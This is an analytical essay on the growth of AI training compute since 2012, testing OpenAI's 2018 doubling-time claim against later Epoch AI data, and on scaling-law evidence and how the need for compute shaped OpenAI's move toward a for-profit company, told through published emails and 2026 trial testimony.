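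These dates are somewhat late because Lohn and Musser's trend line is low. The line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out. Extended backward at 3.4 months per doubling, it falls to about 36 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, roughly one-fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. A line starting from AlphaGo Zero would have reached each of these costs about 19 months earlier.

The fitted line's low position also explains how Lohn and Musser could write that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3 when Lyzhov thought it had ended in 2018. AlphaGo Zero was so far above the line that its record could stand for a year and a half before the line caught up. When GPT-3 appeared, at about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, it was less than a factor of six below the line, or about eight months behind it.

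Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. They were less accurate in expecting later progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They also reported that some experts doubted whether models like GPT-3 could be split across many more chips. But in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3.

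### Growth since 2020

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026. Its 90 percent range for annual growth is four to six times.

The growth in compute comes from more chips, longer training runs and faster chips. In a breakdown of the trend since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, additional chips account for about 40 percent of the growth and longer runs for about a third. The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the overall growth in compute, partly because some models lack one or more of the figures. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year.

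Some language-model figures seem to support OpenAI's original rate. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis found that compute for notable language models had grown by a factor of 9.5 a year since 2017, doubling every 3.7 months. Compute for OpenAI's models grew about as fast. In *AI Loops 101*, Parekh (2026) cites New York Times figures of 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion, or 10^27, for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is a 50-million-fold increase in eight years, with a doubling time of just under four months.

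But language models were catching up. GPT-1 used about one nine-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute, so OpenAI could greatly expand its language models without setting a compute record. Among the ten largest language models, compute growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they reached the scale of the largest AI systems of any kind. Still, the compute used to train OpenAI's own GPT models grew, on average, at close to the 2018 rate up to 2026.

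Epoch AI also checked its slower rate against GPT-4. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 would have led to a training run of 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. A 3.4-month doubling would have given nearly 3 × 10^26. But this test relies on hindsight. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on which models it included.

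Compute estimates for the newest record models are uncertain. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million, but much of this rests on vague public statements by xAI. By these figures, each chip averaged about 56 percent of its top speed, well above the 30 percent typical of a good program. Either the compute estimate is too high or xAI ran the chips unusually efficiently, perhaps by using less precise numbers.

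GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27, is about twice as large as the record set in mid-2025. At fivefold annual growth, the record should have increased about five times within a year. Either growth has slowed recently or the largest runs are missing from the public figures. A larger run may well exist, because Musk's SpaceX wrote in a May 2026 securities filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at its newer Colossus II data center.

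Epoch AI's newsletter article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions limited data on closed models since early 2025. Where developers published too little, Epoch AI has inferred some models' compute from their benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for tracking growth, but nobody can use them to test whether compute improves scores.

The largest run also doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. It predicted that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5, and this seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra.

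### Extending the line to 2026

AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. From the end of 2017 to the end of 2026 is 108 months, so OpenAI's unrounded doubling time of 3.43 months gives

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(108/3.43) ≈ 5 × 10^32 FLOP.

This is about a million times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and 500,000 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The largest known data center, Colossus II, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and would need about 35,000 years to do that much arithmetic at 30 percent of full speed. Starting from Lohn and Musser's lower line gives about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, which is still about 20,000 times the GPT-6 Astra figure.

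A benchmark from Carey's article also shows the shortfall. He multiplied a middling estimate of the computing speed needed to simulate a human brain, 10^18 operations per second, by the 18 years of a childhood to get about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. On OpenAI's trend, the largest training run would have reached that total within three and a half years, but reaching it took about eight.

The 3.4-month rate failed badly as a forecast. But the record for training compute still grew about 6,000-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra, doubling every eight or nine months even from that unusually high starting point. It would have grown about 23-fold at the pace of Moore's law. The part of Claim 1 about compute growing fast therefore holds without OpenAI's number.

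### What could slow growth next

The claim also says that growth can go on. One limit is the length of a training run. Suppose a laboratory has to finish by a fixed date, and uses the chips and methods available on the day it starts. An earlier start gives it more time but worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate r per year, what a run of T years achieves is proportional to

T × e^(−rT),

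which is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold for the same price, or about fourfold together. That makes r about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. Runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach this length around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, fivefold growth falls to about 3.6-fold. Laboratories could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

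They have some room to do that. At 30 percent of full speed, Colossus II could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in under four weeks, or complete a run about ten times as large in 8.6 months. But according to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled only every seven months since August 2024, which is slower than fivefold growth a year.

Electricity is the next constraint. Epoch AI calculated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt campuses under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year for four years after GPT-6 Astra, it would reach about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, twice the top of that range. A laboratory would probably have to train one model across several sites to reach that level.

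Chip production is also growing too slowly to sustain a 3.4-month doubling. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Training runs can grow faster than chip production for a while if the leading laboratories take a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the top five laboratories probably had less than half of those chips at the end of 2025. If two companies have a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, they will have about four fifths within five years.

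After that they can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI expects companies to be spending about $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers by the end of 2026. To keep up fourfold growth, they would then have to more than double that spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Carey made the same argument in 2018 about a faster trend and much smaller budgets. It is stronger now because companies are approaching the limit. Even if spending stayed flat, though, they would keep adding chips for years, so growth is more likely to slow than to stop.

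## Why OpenAI expected more compute to give better results before 2020

The 2018 chart shows how much arithmetic went into the largest training runs, but not how much the results improved. That depends on how quickly error falls as compute grows. If a system's error were inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.3, the 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would cut the error 44-fold. If the power were 0.05, the same increase would not quite halve it.

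OpenAI had only its remark about predictable gains in many domains to bridge this gap, and the post gives no figures for it. OpenAI adds that compute often complements better algorithms, and acknowledges in an appendix that massive compute is "certainly not a requirement to produce important results". Important results that used little compute don't refute claim 2, because a method can need little compute at first and still improve with more, as the transformer did. But they mean that nobody can infer the effect of compute from a list of famous systems that also differ in method, data and task.

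### Whether fast growth meant poor returns

In December 2018 Garfinkel argued that the trend was a reason to expect less from additional compute. Researchers already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012. If compute had grown much faster than they thought, that improvement had taken much more compute than they thought, and they had been overestimating how much additional compute improved results.

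OpenAI compared the growth in compute with Moore's law, under which compute would have doubled 2.8 times over the period instead of about 18. Anyone who had assumed the slower rate and credited all the progress to compute had overestimated the value of one doubling more than sixfold. If growth then fell back to the pace of Moore's law, progress from compute would slow to a seventh of its earlier rate.

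Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people read similar figures that way in other fields. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady, and the industry treats that as a problem. He wanted a clear reason for treating AI differently. He also pointed out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, and would be of little use for predicting future progress if that progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

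In a footnote, Garfinkel suggested that optimists could reply in three steps: estimate the computing power of a human brain, argue that AI projects would reach it before growth in computing power stopped, and argue that this much power would be nearly enough to train systems that do much of what people do. Faster growth would then bring such systems sooner, even if each doubling before that threshold brought little progress. He doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. The third looks weakest, since a computer as fast as a brain still needs a learning method that uses the speed well.

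A better reply, which did not depend on brains, was that poor returns can still follow a regular pattern. A laboratory that knows how much the next tenfold increase in compute will improve results can decide whether to pay for it. By the time Garfinkel wrote, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu had published evidence of such a pattern.

### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested leading networks for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and cut it into pieces, each about twice as large as the one before. For each piece, they searched for the network size and training settings that gave the lowest error on examples kept out of training. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

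In every domain, over a wide range, the error followed a power law:

error = α × m^β,

where m is the number of training examples, α depends on the problem and β is a negative exponent. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^β. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the result is a straight line with slope β. The last column below uses the measured exponents to work out how much more data would halve the error if the line continued. For text, the error is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word or character.

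| Task | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing images | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Transcribing speech | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting text by character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting text by word | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, meaning that halving the error would take four times or twice as much data. Real problems needed much more data than that, and language needed the most.

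Better network designs lowered the line but did not make it steeper. Two different kinds of word-prediction network had almost the same exponent, and doubling the depth of one moved its line by only about 1.5 percent. If this held generally, a better design would bring a one-time gain, while more data and larger models would keep improving results. Hestness and colleagues wrote that advances in design "often depend on unreliable epiphany", and recommended scale as the lower-risk complement. Their argument, published five months before *AI and compute*, is close to claim 2.

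They did not expect the line to continue forever. With very little data, a network can only guess, so its error stays flat. With enough data, the error should reach a floor set by mislabeled examples and the unpredictable parts of the task. They saw this floor in toy problems but not in real ones.

The experiments varied the amount of data rather than compute, but the two are linked because larger training sets needed larger networks. For word prediction, the best network size grew roughly as m^0.69, where m is the size of the training set. Training arithmetic is proportional to parameters times tokens, so with the same number of passes through the data it would grow as m^1.69. The loss would then fall as compute raised to the power −0.066/1.69, or about −0.04, so ten times the compute would cut it by about 9 percent. Hestness and colleagues did not publish this curve, but they concluded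 that each faster generation of chips should bring a predictable improvement in accuracy.

So Garfinkel was right to suspect poor returns, at least in language, but the returns were regular enough to use in planning. Whether a 9 percent lower loss is worth ten times the money depends on what the model can do at the lower loss.

The lines themselves should be treated with caution. The largest networks tended to do worse than the power law predicted. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to bad training settings and searched harder for good ones, which brought the word-prediction networks back to the line or just above it. They were probably right, but researchers who keep tuning whenever a point misses the line will tend to get straight lines. The word-prediction experiments also covered only a 400-fold range of data, so extrapolating the result across several more orders of magnitude was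 risky.

A stricter test is to predict the results of large runs from small ones. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) fitted one equation relating error to both model size and data size. According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), a thesis that includes this work, the equation predicted full-scale results with an average error under 5 percent when fitted only to networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. The full-scale runs needed roughly 128 times as much arithmetic as the largest runs used for the fit. This is the kind of evidence claim 2 requires, but it appeared in September 2019, two months after Microsoft's first investment.

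OpenAI's researchers knew of the Baidu results. Amodei was first author of the DeepSpeech2 paper, which Hestness and colleagues cite as an earlier case of errors falling as a power law with more data. In December 2018, he and two colleagues cited the Baidu paper in their own work on scaling and thanked Hestness for comments on a draft.

### How many chips one run can use

That work was about a different problem, the batch size past which adding more chips to a training run hardly helps.

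McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a way to predict that size. At each step of training, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. The ideal gradient would average over all possible training data, and a batch gives only an estimate of it. A small batch is enough when the examples produce similar gradients, but the program needs a large one when their gradients differ widely.

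The gradient noise scale measures this disagreement. In its simple form, it is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, added up over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If N is the noise scale and B is the batch size, then

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + N/B).

When B is far below N, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step, so twice as many chips can finish training in about half the time. When B equals N, each step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91 percent of the maximum, which speeds up training only 1.8 times.

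McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula by training networks at many batch sizes, retuning the learning rate for each, and recording how quickly the networks reached fixed levels of performance. They used these results to measure the batch size beyond which the gains from larger batches fade, and compared it with the noise scale. The figures are averages over a training run.

| Task | Measured limit | Noise scale |
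|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (images) | 200 | 900 |
| ImageNet photographs (images) | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Predicting text (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari games (frames) | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota 2, one-on-one (frames) | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale is usually within a factor of ten of the measured limit, which is rough but useful because the limits range from dozens to millions. The largest error, a factor of 20, was for a network that compresses pictures of house numbers, which had a noise scale of 2 and a measured limit of 40. The researchers lacked the resources to measure the limit for five-on-five Dota 2, so they took the batch size already in use, about 8 million, as a minimum.

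Harder tasks had higher noise scales, and the noise scale typically rose tenfold or more during training. A network first learns obvious features that nearly every example shares, such as edges in photographs, and later learns subtler ones that take many examples to detect. Larger text-prediction networks also ended up with higher noise scales, but only because they reached a lower loss. Better models on harder problems should therefore be able to use more chips. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) connected this to *AI and compute* and described the result as removing one potential limit on the growth of AI systems.

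This is good evidence for claim 1, that compute could keep growing, but it adds little to claim 2. The experiments measured how fast more chips could reach a fixed level of performance, not how much better a model would get with ten times the compute. OpenAI blurred this difference when it wrote that continued growth in compute highlighted the possibility of rapid increases in capabilities, because that follows only if more compute makes models more capable.

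### What the Dota 2 team saw

OpenAI saw evidence that more compute gave better results in its own work on the video game Dota 2. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Brockman said that the researcher Jakub Pachocki trained the first version of the bot that played one-on-one Dota 2 in 2017 on 16 processor cores, according to The Verge (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). He said that the team doubled the cores every week and the bot got twice as good each time. The team expected the gains to "peter out", he said, but they never did.

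The processor cores ran copies of the game, in which the bot played against itself, while GPUs used the results to adjust the network. More cores gave the bot more experience per day. In June 2018 OpenAI said the final one-on-one system had used 60,000 cores and 256 GPUs. Going from 16 cores to 60,000 takes about 12 doublings, and the project ran for 23 weeks from its first results in March 2017 to its public win over a former world champion in August. The account of weekly doublings is plausible if they continued for about half of that time.

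The cores were probably not the only reason the bot improved. In *More on Dota 2* (2017), published days after the match, OpenAI attributed the improvement to "every part of the system", including new features, better algorithms and larger scale. That November, in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Brockman said that some of the rises in the bot's skill rating came from training the same experiment for longer, but many came after someone had a new idea or made a small change. For example, when a professional beat the bot by buying an unusual item early, the team added that purchase to the bot's practice games.

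OpenAI trained a version of the bot on less hardware, 4,500 cores and 16 GPUs, and it reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the main bot. But this version received a reward only for winning or losing, while the main bot earned points for smaller achievements along the way, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from the hardware.

The stronger evidence is that the team had expected to fail without new methods. Researchers generally believed that reinforcement learning would need fundamental advances to handle a 45-minute game in which an early move may bring a benefit only much later. OpenAI Five, the five-on-five successor, learned to beat amateur teams with a scaled-up version of an existing algorithm on 128,000 cores. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that this was "contrary to our own expectations" and that researchers had not been giving current algorithms enough credit.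 Brockman talked about waiting for the magic to run out in an article published that month, *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018), so he did not invent the story for the trial.

The experience gave OpenAI good reason to try scaling up before looking for a new method, but it was a weaker guide to other fields. A bot that plays itself can generate as much experience as its owners will pay for, while a language model needs text that people have written. Brockman had only a hint that scale would help with language. He told Y Combinator about a model trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, which also learned, without any instruction, to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones, though a slightly smaller model did not. He said of a larger model, "we don't know because we can't run those models yet".

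### "The Bitter Lesson" and the "big blob of compute"

In March 2019, the month OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that many people now cite as the classic case for scale. Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI history that general methods that take advantage of computation win in the end "by a large margin". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but methods based on search or learning overtook these programs once computers became fast enough.

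Sutton's evidence is a set of historical cases, without a curve or an exponent, so it can't be used to predict how much a particular increase in compute will improve results. His explanation also relies on the falling cost of computation, which gives every researcher far more of it within a decade or so, whereas the growth in OpenAI's chart came mostly from buying more chips. A laboratory could fully accept the bitter lesson, choose methods that scale, and wait for prices to fall. It needs billions of dollars only if it wants the results before its rivals, which claims 3 and 4 cover.

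The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) objected that human ingenuity had only moved into the design of the networks. Image-recognition networks, for instance, work well partly because people built in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. He also noted that Moore's law was slowing. The Baidu experiments may partly answer his point about design, since better designs lowered the error without changing how fast it fell with more data. But those experiments compared existing designs, and a new one might still change that rate.

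Amodei says he had reached Sutton's conclusion earlier. In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel about a document he had written called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. Most of these are not compute, despite the document's name. Amodei recalled that early language models generalized poorly from narrow collections of text, and that this changed only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the internet.

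The document's date is uncertain. Amodei said he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document. Slides from Hot Chips (2024), a chip-industry conference, date GPT-1 to June 2018. If the slides are right and Amodei remembered the order correctly, he wrote the document after *AI and compute*. Either way, the document records what one senior researcher believed and does not test that belief.

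Amodei told Fortune (2023) that a group within OpenAI believed more strongly than most people there that models would keep improving as they received more compute. But he also told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that the trend would lead where he hoped.

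## How the need for compute became the case for a for-profit company, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI's founders believed more compute would give better results, and between 2017 and 2019 they considered several ways to pay for it, including seeking larger donations, merging with a chip company, joining Tesla and selling stakes to investors. Much of the evidence about these discussions comes from emails and text messages that OpenAI (2024) published that December, while Musk was suing it for betraying its charitable mission. OpenAI chose the messages to support its own case and blacked out parts of them, so the record is incomplete. But the messages are dated, Musk wrote several of them, and a few contain admissions that hurt OpenAI. In the spring of 2026, the main participants testified under oath about the same events at a trial in Oakland, California.

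### From key ideas to big experiments

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later the laboratory's chief scientist, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". Computers might also be too slow, he wrote, but nobody could tell. He thought large clusters of chips were well worth having, but less important than people who come up with powerful ideas.

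By June 2017 Sutskever gave compute much more weight. In an update to Musk and Brockman, he wrote that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster had once been useful only for running many experiments side by side, an advantage small enough that a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, which could be 100 times bigger than anything one machine could run in a similar time. Sutskever thought a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to compete.

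Sutskever used OpenAI's own work on Dota 2 as an example. Every experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for the simpler one-on-one game with very small networks. The five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times as large. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

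On July 12 Sutskever sent a longer email with the subject line "The business of building AGI". He began by saying that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. Researchers find it hard to keep an experiment in their heads for longer than that, and if it finishes sooner, they train a bigger model. When every run lasts about a week, its size depends only on how many chips a laboratory has and how fast they are, so a laboratory with better hardware can attempt things that others can't.

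The rule was only approximately right. AlexNet trained for five to six days and Google's translation system for nine, but DeepMind and others soon trained systems for longer, and according to Epoch AI, the largest runs have become about 1.5 times longer every year since 2018. Sutskever didn't think hardware was enough. He compared AI to physics, where researchers need a large enough particle accelerator to make discoveries but still have to do the thinking themselves. He listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another. He wrote that history indicated researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he drew the history from problems that researchers had already solved.

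### What Sutskever wanted to buy

In the July email, Sutskever said he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying the hardware would cost at most $12 million, and running it would cost another $5 million to $6 million over the next year. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 and for OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up that was designing hardware for neural networks.

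Buying 5,000 GPUs would not have given OpenAI any such advantage. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo alone. OpenAI's disadvantage in GPUs helps explain why Sutskever was so interested in an unusual chip that Google couldn't buy.

A charity could also afford the first year's bill of at most $18 million, as OpenAI received $33.2 million in donations in 2017. But Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware, a ceiling more than 800 times the cost of the chips he was asking for.

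Brockman later gave a higher figure for OpenAI's spending on compute in 2017. He testified in May 2026 that it had been roughly $30 million, compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's tax filing, which puts its total expenses for 2017 at $28.7 million. Brockman may have included the full price of computers that OpenAI bought outright, which accountants would spread over several years, or he may have been remembering the whole budget. His figure is good enough to show how much spending has grown since 2017, but too uncertain to establish what share of OpenAI's spending that year went on compute.

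Sutskever's forecast for hardware was far too optimistic. He saw "good reason to believe" that deep learning hardware would get ten times faster each year for four or five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster overall. Epoch AI estimates that the chips used in large training runs have sped up by about 1.4 times a year since 2018, or about fourfold in four years. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and AI to be consistently winning programming competitions, but neither had happened by the summer of 2020.

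OpenAI was right to expect that it would need much more money, but faster chips, the reason Sutskever gave in July 2017, would have made the need smaller than it turned out to be. *AI and compute* gives the same growth rate, tenfold a year, but most of that growth came from researchers using more chips, which costs far more than waiting for faster ones. Sutskever's $10 billion figure may have depended on chips getting faster.

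### The first for-profit plan

The discussion turned to OpenAI's legal structure the day after Sutskever's email. Brockman met Musk on July 13 and talked about a merger with Cerebras. That night he wrote to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which he didn't list.

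A week later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman answered with a three-stage plan. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing AI research and hardware in 2018, and eventually turn into a government project. He gave the date of the last stage as "??".

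On August 11, OpenAI's bot beat some of the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Altman testified at the trial that Musk said right after the win that they had to "figure out how to get way more capital", according to AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report. Sutskever, another witness, also traced the discussion of a for-profit company to the victory. But the July messages show that this discussion had begun about a month earlier, so the victory probably made an existing plan more urgent.

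Sutskever told the jury he had concluded that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". His reason was that the brain is a big computer, with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections between them. The comparison is a reason to expect that AGI needs a lot of compute, but it can't show how much that compute would cost or how soon anyone would have to buy it. To judge the cost and timing, the founders relied on their guesses about hardware and on what Google was doing.

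They also believed they had little time. In the July email, Sutskever estimated that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might have enough compute to produce AGI, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years, which would have meant AGI between 2023 and 2025. Others at OpenAI were somewhat more cautious. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. OpenAI's leaders did not think they could wait for computers to get cheaper, as a laboratory that expected AGI in 50 years could.

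### Whether the compute trend came first

OpenAI published *AI and compute* in May 2018, ten months after Brockman proposed a for-profit company, so the published analysis cannot have started the move away from a nonprofit.

An unpublished version of the "AI and Compute" analysis might have contributed to the case for a for-profit company. An unofficial summary of *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, on Pedro Doria's wiki describes what Brockman called "OpenAI's Law", a doctrine that the compute used in leading AI research must grow at an extraordinary pace. According to the summary, Brockman and Sutskever worked out the doctrine while Musk was growing impatient with DeepMind's successes, and it then made the nonprofit model unworkable because donors could not pay for so many GPUs. Wink's reader's notes on the same book also mention the law, compare it to Moore's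 law, and add that it later grew into the scaling laws. Both accounts rely on Hao's book, so they don't confirm each other. Neither gives a date for the law, though the summary places it before Musk's departure in February 2018.

Researchers could have spotted the trend by the summer of 2017. OpenAI's later estimates for AlexNet and Google's translation system, which were four years apart, imply that compute doubled about every three and a half months over that period. The estimate for the translation system could be wrong by a factor of three either way, but that would only change the doubling time to about 3.1 or 4.0 months. Sutskever, who had worked on machine translation at Google, gave much of the explanation in his July email, ten months before OpenAI published it. He pointed out that Google had recently used 100 times the usual compute to search for a better network design, and that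 Facebook had trained one image model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency.

The emails that OpenAI chose to publish don't contain a fitted trend or a doubling time. The 2018 analysis includes AlphaZero, so OpenAI could not have completed it before December 2017. In its March 2024 account, OpenAI described a different calculation, which its leaders began in early 2017, of how much compute an AGI might need. That calculation estimates the eventual level of spending rather than how fast it is rising. The earliest emails about compute in OpenAI's collection are from June 2017, and the only overall cost for hardware in the 2017 emails is Sutskever's "less than $10B". OpenAI's later statement that everyone understood the need for billions of dollars *a year* goes further than its documents from that summer.

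OpenAI's leaders probably became convinced in the first half of 2017 that they needed much more compute, mainly through Dota 2 and by watching Google, before Amodei and Hernandez measured a trend that fitted that belief. The analysis may still have strengthened their case in 2018, when they were looking for investors, but the published documents don't show anyone using it that way.

### Why the first plan failed

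The founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, but they couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares, according to a message from Zilis on September 4. OpenAI recalled him saying on a call that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. On September 13, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, and at 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. Two days later, his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the purpose.

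Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but on September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they had been careless not to think of this earlier. They also said they didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted to letting "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their own decisions.

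Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over. He wrote that the others could leave and start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

OpenAI's need for compute hadn't changed by September 21, 2017, the day after, but it stayed a nonprofit for another 18 months. Needing capital could make a for-profit company attractive, but people would still have to agree on who should own it.

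The quarrel also exposed another weakness in relying on donations. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped in the middle of the negotiations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) puts his total donations at at least $38 million. OpenAI wrote in its March 2024 account that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, filled the gap so that it could pay salaries and keep running. Depending so heavily on one donor gave OpenAI good reason to look for other money, even if its computing bill never grew.

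### Other ways to raise the money

OpenAI's leaders spent the winter looking for alternatives. One was an initial coin offering, which meant selling new cryptocurrency tokens to the public to raise money. On January 31, 2018, Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had come to a similar view. Musk saw two ways forward: a major expansion of OpenAI, paid for by donations, or of AI work at Tesla. Without one of them, he wrote, OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

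Of all the emails, Brockman's answer that evening comes closest to showing that donors would not give enough. He and Sutskever had found an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments" among the people they had approached, but he gave no amounts. Over the next three years he wanted to build custom AI hardware, a massive data center and the best software team in the field, and to increase the staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He also wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty should be to humanity. Altman was already working on a way to raise money without a public offering.

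Tesla could have covered the cost of compute. By OpenAI's account, Musk's proposal included an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially. The staff turned it down because they didn't want to work at Tesla. In an October 2022 draft reply to a complaint from Musk, someone at OpenAI, apparently Altman, wrote that OpenAI had seen no other structure that could raise the necessary capital and also preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". The theory that AI progress depends on compute supports the need for capital, which ruled out relying on donations, but not the second condition, which ruled out Tesla.

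Musk left the board in February 2018. In December, seven months after *AI and compute*, he sent the email that reporters quoted most often during the trial. Even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He gave OpenAI zero chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically. Musk didn't estimate compute or mention the trend in *AI and compute*, and he judged how much money was enough only by what a rival could spend.

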